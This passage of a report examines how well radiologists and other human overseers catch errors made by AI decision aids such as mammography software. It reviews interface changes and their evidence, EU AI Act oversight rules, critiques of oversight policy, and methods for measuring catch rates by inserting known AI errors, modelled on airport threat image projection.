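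The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it amounts to about two decisions out of 40. Deletion lowered the miss rate by about 6 points on the cancers the AI called normal, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Five radiologists made all these decisions, and they faced no real legal risk. An experimenter read each AI result aloud over a video call and wrote down the radiologist's answer, which may have made it awkward to disagree with the AI.

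If a hospital deletes the AI's advice, it can't later check how its radiologists responded to errors. It could instead keep the record and make clear that radiologists are free to disagree with the AI.

In the study's other comparison, drawing a box around the suspicious region made radiologists more likely to act on cancers the AI had correctly identified, which is a good reason to use boxes. The study has not shown that boxes help radiologists catch cancers the AI misses, because the session with boxes always came last.

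### Marking more regions

Lowering the threshold at which the AI marks a finding reduces the number of AI misses that people have to catch. The FDA's summary for Transpara lists the software's sensitivity on two-dimensional mammograms at three settings. The table applies these sensitivities to a hypothetical 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer.

| Specificity | Cancers the software misses | Healthy women it flags | Cancer among unflagged women |
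|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 19 | 297 | 1 in 500 |
| 80% | 5 | 1,980 | 1 in 1,650 |
| 70% | 3 | 2,970 | 1 in 2,670 |

Moving from the first setting to the second adds about 117 flags on healthy women for each AI miss it prevents, while moving from the second to the third adds about 450. As misses become rarer, radiologists will probably also catch a smaller share of those that remain.

That smaller share would matter little if radiologists kept acting on the correct marks. A radiologist who acts on 95% of correct marks and catches 39% of the AI's misses, as Taib's readers did, finds about 84 of the 100 cancers at the first setting. At the second, she finds 90 even if she catches none of the remaining misses. But if the extra false marks lead her to act on only 85% of correct ones, she finds 81. Users of old CAD dismissed many correct marks, which suggests that this danger is real.

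Extra reading time may be a much smaller problem than extra recalls. If each newly flagged examination took 9 seconds longer to read, as heavily marked cases did in Taib's study, the second setting would add about four hours of reading per 10,000 women.

None of these studies tested the same radiologists with the same software at different thresholds, so the argument for lower thresholds is based on calculation. PowerLook shows at most five findings in each three-dimensional image set because radiologists who tried prototypes on demonstration cases thought more would be distracting. The limit is therefore based on their opinion rather than on a measurement of what they missed.

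### Keeping the two readings separate

The surest way to keep the AI from influencing a radiologist is to hide its output from her. She and the software assess the examination separately, and another radiologist settles any disagreement. She is then as likely to find a cancer the software misses as she would be on her own. Jain's display of evidence without a verdict and Xu's subtask delegation partly follow the same principle.

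Trials have tested this arrangement on real screening examinations, and in one of them, ScreenTrustCAD, detection rose slightly. Patterson and Kunar cite research by Ng and colleagues in which AI used as an independent supporting reader did as well as a second human reader, and sometimes better. Kunar also describes a laboratory experiment in which two people who judged mammograms independently missed fewer rare cancers between them, because combining their answers offset the usual reluctance to report a rare target.

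The extra work is modest. Suppose the software wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, the radiologist wrongly flags 4%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 68 of every 1,000 healthy women, and a second radiologist has to look at those instead of all 1,000.

The weak point of separate reading is the final decision. If the radiologist suspects a cancer and the software does not, whoever settles the disagreement may wrongly side with the software. A clinic could reduce this risk by not telling that person which opinion came from the AI. With separate reading, the radiologist also loses any help the software's marks would give during the search.

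The only radiologist in a clinic could record her own reading first and see the AI's result only if it differed from hers. The safety net in PRAIM worked similarly, except that radiologists could see a "normal" tag before they decided. This routine would not prevent her from abandoning a correct reading after seeing the AI's result, as Pesapane's radiologists often did.

### Which changes have the best evidence?

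The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence that each change helps people catch the software's errors, not how much it improves overall accuracy. Separate reading comes first partly because it needs less evidence, since output a radiologist never sees can't mislead her.

| Change | Evidence on the software's errors | Tested on experts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate readings | Removes the AI's influence on the first reader; good results in screening | Yes |
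| 2. Forced thought | Less overreliance than with explanations alone | Not in the main test |
| 3. Reading first, marks second | Fewer misses with misplaced marks, no clear gain with missing ones | Main test on lay people; little protection for six radiologists |
| 4. No all-clear message | Fewer misses in total | No |
| 5. Marks on request | Better overall accuracy in one study, no gain in two others | Yes, in the favourable study |
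| 6. Deleting the AI's result | A difference of one or two decisions | Yes, five radiologists |
| 7. Larger marks for stronger evidence | An association that the images themselves could explain | Yes, eight readers |
| 8. Lower threshold | Fewer errors to catch, but no direct test of how readers respond | No |
| 9. Stating the system's accuracy | No fewer misses, and more false alarms with poorer systems | Not in the controlled test |

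## How can an organisation find out whether its overseers catch errors?

A hospital that adopts one of these routines still does not know how many of the software's errors its own radiologists catch. European law will soon require human oversight of such software, but it does not require anyone to count how many errors the overseers catch.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in medicine, hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, which the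 article calls automation bias.

A hospital or employer that uses the system must itself choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe this division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and users as asymmetric.

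None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that legislators postponed both dates, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

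The delay matters for radiology because EU medical device law has no human oversight requirement of its own, as Hogan Lovells notes in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. The delayed requirement could also change before it applies. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the coming revision of device law to settle how the two sets of rules apply together.

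Neither article requires a hospital to measure its catch rate. A training session might be enough to make radiologists aware of automation bias, but knowing that the AI made errors did not fully protect the radiologists in Bernstein's and Matsumoto's studies.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that a person keep the final say, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people have not been shown to have.

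Green's argument rests partly on experiments like those in radiology, in which people follow bad advice and override good advice. It also draws on cases from practice, such as police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Green also points to an old paradox of automation, in which an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to notice when the algorithm is wrong.

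Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight does harm by reassuring the public that a poor system is safe to use and by shifting blame from the managers who bought the system to the employee who approved its output. Green would therefore make agencies justify each algorithm in public before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Without that evidence, they should not use the algorithm in that decision.

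Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that there is a strong case for requiring proof of competence, but notes that this is difficult when people disagree about the right decision. A hospital can check whether a patient had cancer, but officials may not agree on what counts as a fair welfare decision. Laux also doubts that human overseers can be judged in general, and recommends testing them on the particular system they use. Laux reads the AI Act proposal as not requiring such tests. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the law should require them.

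Other researchers have replied by asking what makes oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses this question, which it describes as neglected. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their view, catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them, and whether she can act on them.

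Oversight sometimes works. Green cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the radiologists in Taib's study caught 39% of the AI's misses. But the argument about who should have to supply the evidence does not depend on oversight always failing. Catch rates among Matsumoto's three radiologists ranged from 8% to 71%, so a hospital has no grounds for assuming that its own rate is high.

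### Why routine work does not reveal the catch rate

Consider a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women and software that misses 10% of cancers.

5,000 × 0.006 × 0.10 = 3 AI misses a year

If she catches one of these three cancers the AI missed, further tests confirm it within weeks. The two she overlooks may come to light a year or more later, when the women have symptoms or return for screening. Three months after the readings, the clinic's records would therefore show one known AI miss and a catch rate of 100%. If the clinic kept its logs for only six months, it might also have deleted the record of what the software showed her by the time the other two women were diagnosed.

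False marks are much more common than misses. If the software wrongly flags 3% of the 4,970 healthy women, she sees about 149 false marks a year. Suppose she rejects 90% of them and catches one of the three AI misses. Her combined catch rate is about 89%, but it barely depends on how she responds to misses, so a clinic has to report the two rates separately.

Other routine figures are no better at showing whether she catches errors. Her overall accuracy would rise by only 0.03 percentage points if she caught half of the AI's misses instead of none. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends keeping a log of overrides. Such a log shows how often she disagreed with the software, but not how often she should have.

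Recruitment has a similar problem. Employers told the same regulator that their hiring managers reviewed applicants' AI scores, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* page reports that managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants at all. When the AI wrongly gives a good applicant a low score, that is a miss, and the employer may never learn how that person would have done in the job.

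### How many errors does a test need?

The usual formula for estimating a percentage gives the number of AI errors, *n*, that a clinic needs, where *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* is the margin of error:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). A radiologist who encounters three AI misses a year would need 32 years to see that many. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 errors, or 128 years.

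Ten radiologists together would encounter 96 misses in a little over three years. If the clinic only wants to know the average catch rate of those ten, 96 errors shared evenly among them are enough. A manufacturer or regulator that wants to generalise to other radiologists needs more, because the ten may be unusually good or bad. If radiologists' true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same margin takes about 115 errors with 20 radiologists, 150 with ten and 400 with five, and it can't be reached with three, however many errors they see.

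The clinic also has to compare readings with and without the software to see whether it changed anything. It needs about 40 errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of errors caught, and about 385 to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. Waiting for that many errors to occur naturally is impractical for most clinics, so they have to supply the errors themselves.

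### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners in a similar way for years. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system tells her whether the threat was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a version that also displays a message when she misses a projected threat. Many countries require TIP, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger.

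Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues ran the largest test of whether TIP measures anything useful, reported in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags, so the average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year.

Buser and colleagues asked how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, required 93 threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score has consequences for someone's job, required 357 in the first half-year and 728 in the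 last. The numbers rose because average scores rose, and when nearly everyone finds over 90% of the threats, screeners' scores differ too little to tell them apart with fewer threats.

They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP score raised the odds of finding the real item by almost half. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected threats. About a third of projected images look unrealistic, and screeners may have learned to recognise some of them. A clinic should likewise expect its radiologists to catch more inserted errors than natural ones.

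Another limitation of TIP as a precedent is that the X-ray machines in the study did not detect explosives automatically, so screeners were not overruling a machine. TIP also recorded no usable data on false alarms, so a screener could have raised her score by pressing the button more often.

### Inserting AI errors into normal work

Evans and colleagues have shown that a hospital can add old mammograms to its routine screening without radiologists noticing. To measure oversight, the hospital would have to add examinations that its AI gets wrong, along with the AI's output. Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office lists a similar test, "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as an option to consider but not as a measure it expects.

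The best errors to insert are ones the software actually makes. A clinic can run the current version on old examinations with known outcomes, select the cancers it misses, and have experts confirm that each one is visible. The clinic should not take them all from interval cancers, which radiologists also missed and which may be unusually hard to detect. Cancers that a radiologist found without help but the software missed are just as useful. The clinic should also keep the original scores, marks and heatmaps, since an edited score beside an unedited heatmap could reveal the error.

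The clinic should also insert some examinations that the AI gets right. Otherwise a radiologist who recognised an inserted case, perhaps from an odd date or an unfamiliar image style, would know to disagree with the AI. Inserting false marks is less urgent, because she already sees plenty of false marks in routine work and the clinic can follow up those women.

Inserted errors have to be rare. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so frequent insertions would probably make the catch rate look too high. The table continues the example of the radiologist with 5,000 examinations a year. The last two columns count only inserted misses, except in the first row.

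| AI misses inserted per radiologist per year | Cancer among unmarked examinations | Time for one radiologist to reach 96 | Time for ten radiologists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,600 | 32 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 1 in 370 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 50 | 1 in 90 | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 145 (the airport's 2.9%) | 1 in 34 | 8 months | 4 weeks |

Ten a year looks like a reasonable compromise for a clinic of this size. That still makes AI misses about four times as common as usual, but it gives a figure for the whole group within a year. The clinic can't use the results to judge any one radiologist, and should promise not to. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, but they have hundreds of results for each person.

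The clinic also needs to know how hard the inserted cancers are to detect. Where two radiologists read every examination, one could work some sessions with the software's display switched off. The clinic could then randomly assign the inserted cases to be read with or without the display. With 100 readings of these cases in each condition, it could estimate the display's effect to within about 14 percentage points.

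To protect patients from the test itself, the clinic should add separate examinations under invented identities and never remove or change the software's marks on a real woman's mammogram. Someone outside the reading room has to intercept each test case after the radiologist's decision, before it leads to a recall letter or takes up time in a consensus meeting. Radiologists should know that the programme exists but not which cases belong to it.

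Airport screeners get immediate feedback on whether a threat was projected, which helps keep them motivated. But Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system tells her it contains no projected threat. A clinic could avoid this by discussing the inserted cases every few months instead of giving feedback after each one.

The same method suits language models and agents. A company can give its reviewers a stored answer with a known mistake, or a stored agent run in which the agent skipped a page. It should make sure that approving either one sends no message and changes no code. The tests should include omissions as well as false statements.

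### Faults that distort a trial

An organisation that can't insert errors into live work may have to rely on a separate trial, either its own or a manufacturer's. Several common faults in such trials can make an overlay look better or worse than it is.

| Fault | How it distorts the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the overlay last | Usually flatters it, because people have seen the cases or learned to distrust the AI | Randomise the order |
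| Far more findings than in ordinary work | Flatters the catch rate for misses, because people expect to find something | Use realistic prevalence, or insert cases into routine work |
| Far more AI errors than in ordinary work | Understates the average benefit, and may make people unusually suspicious | Report right and wrong cases separately |
| Artificial errors | Can go either way, depending on whether they are easier to spot than real ones | Use the system's own errors with its original output |
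| No unaided readings | Makes hard cases look like overreliance, or hides harm that all the overlays share | Have people judge the same cases without AI |
| Only average accuracy | Hides a falling catch rate when the AI is usually right | Report catch rates for misses and false marks |
| Only trust ratings | Favours overlays that people find convincing | Record decisions |

Pesapane's study of heatmaps, for example, had both a fixed order and artificial errors. Including too many AI errors in a test set can reverse the conclusion about whether an overlay helps, which may be why Taib's and Gommers's studies seemed to disagree. A buyer should therefore ask for separate figures for people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, then weight them by the AI's error rate in her own clinic.

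Trust ratings are the least useful substitute for a catch rate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour distinct from the feeling of trust, and note that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. A radiologist with many scans left to read could give the software a low trust rating and still accept nearly all its findings.
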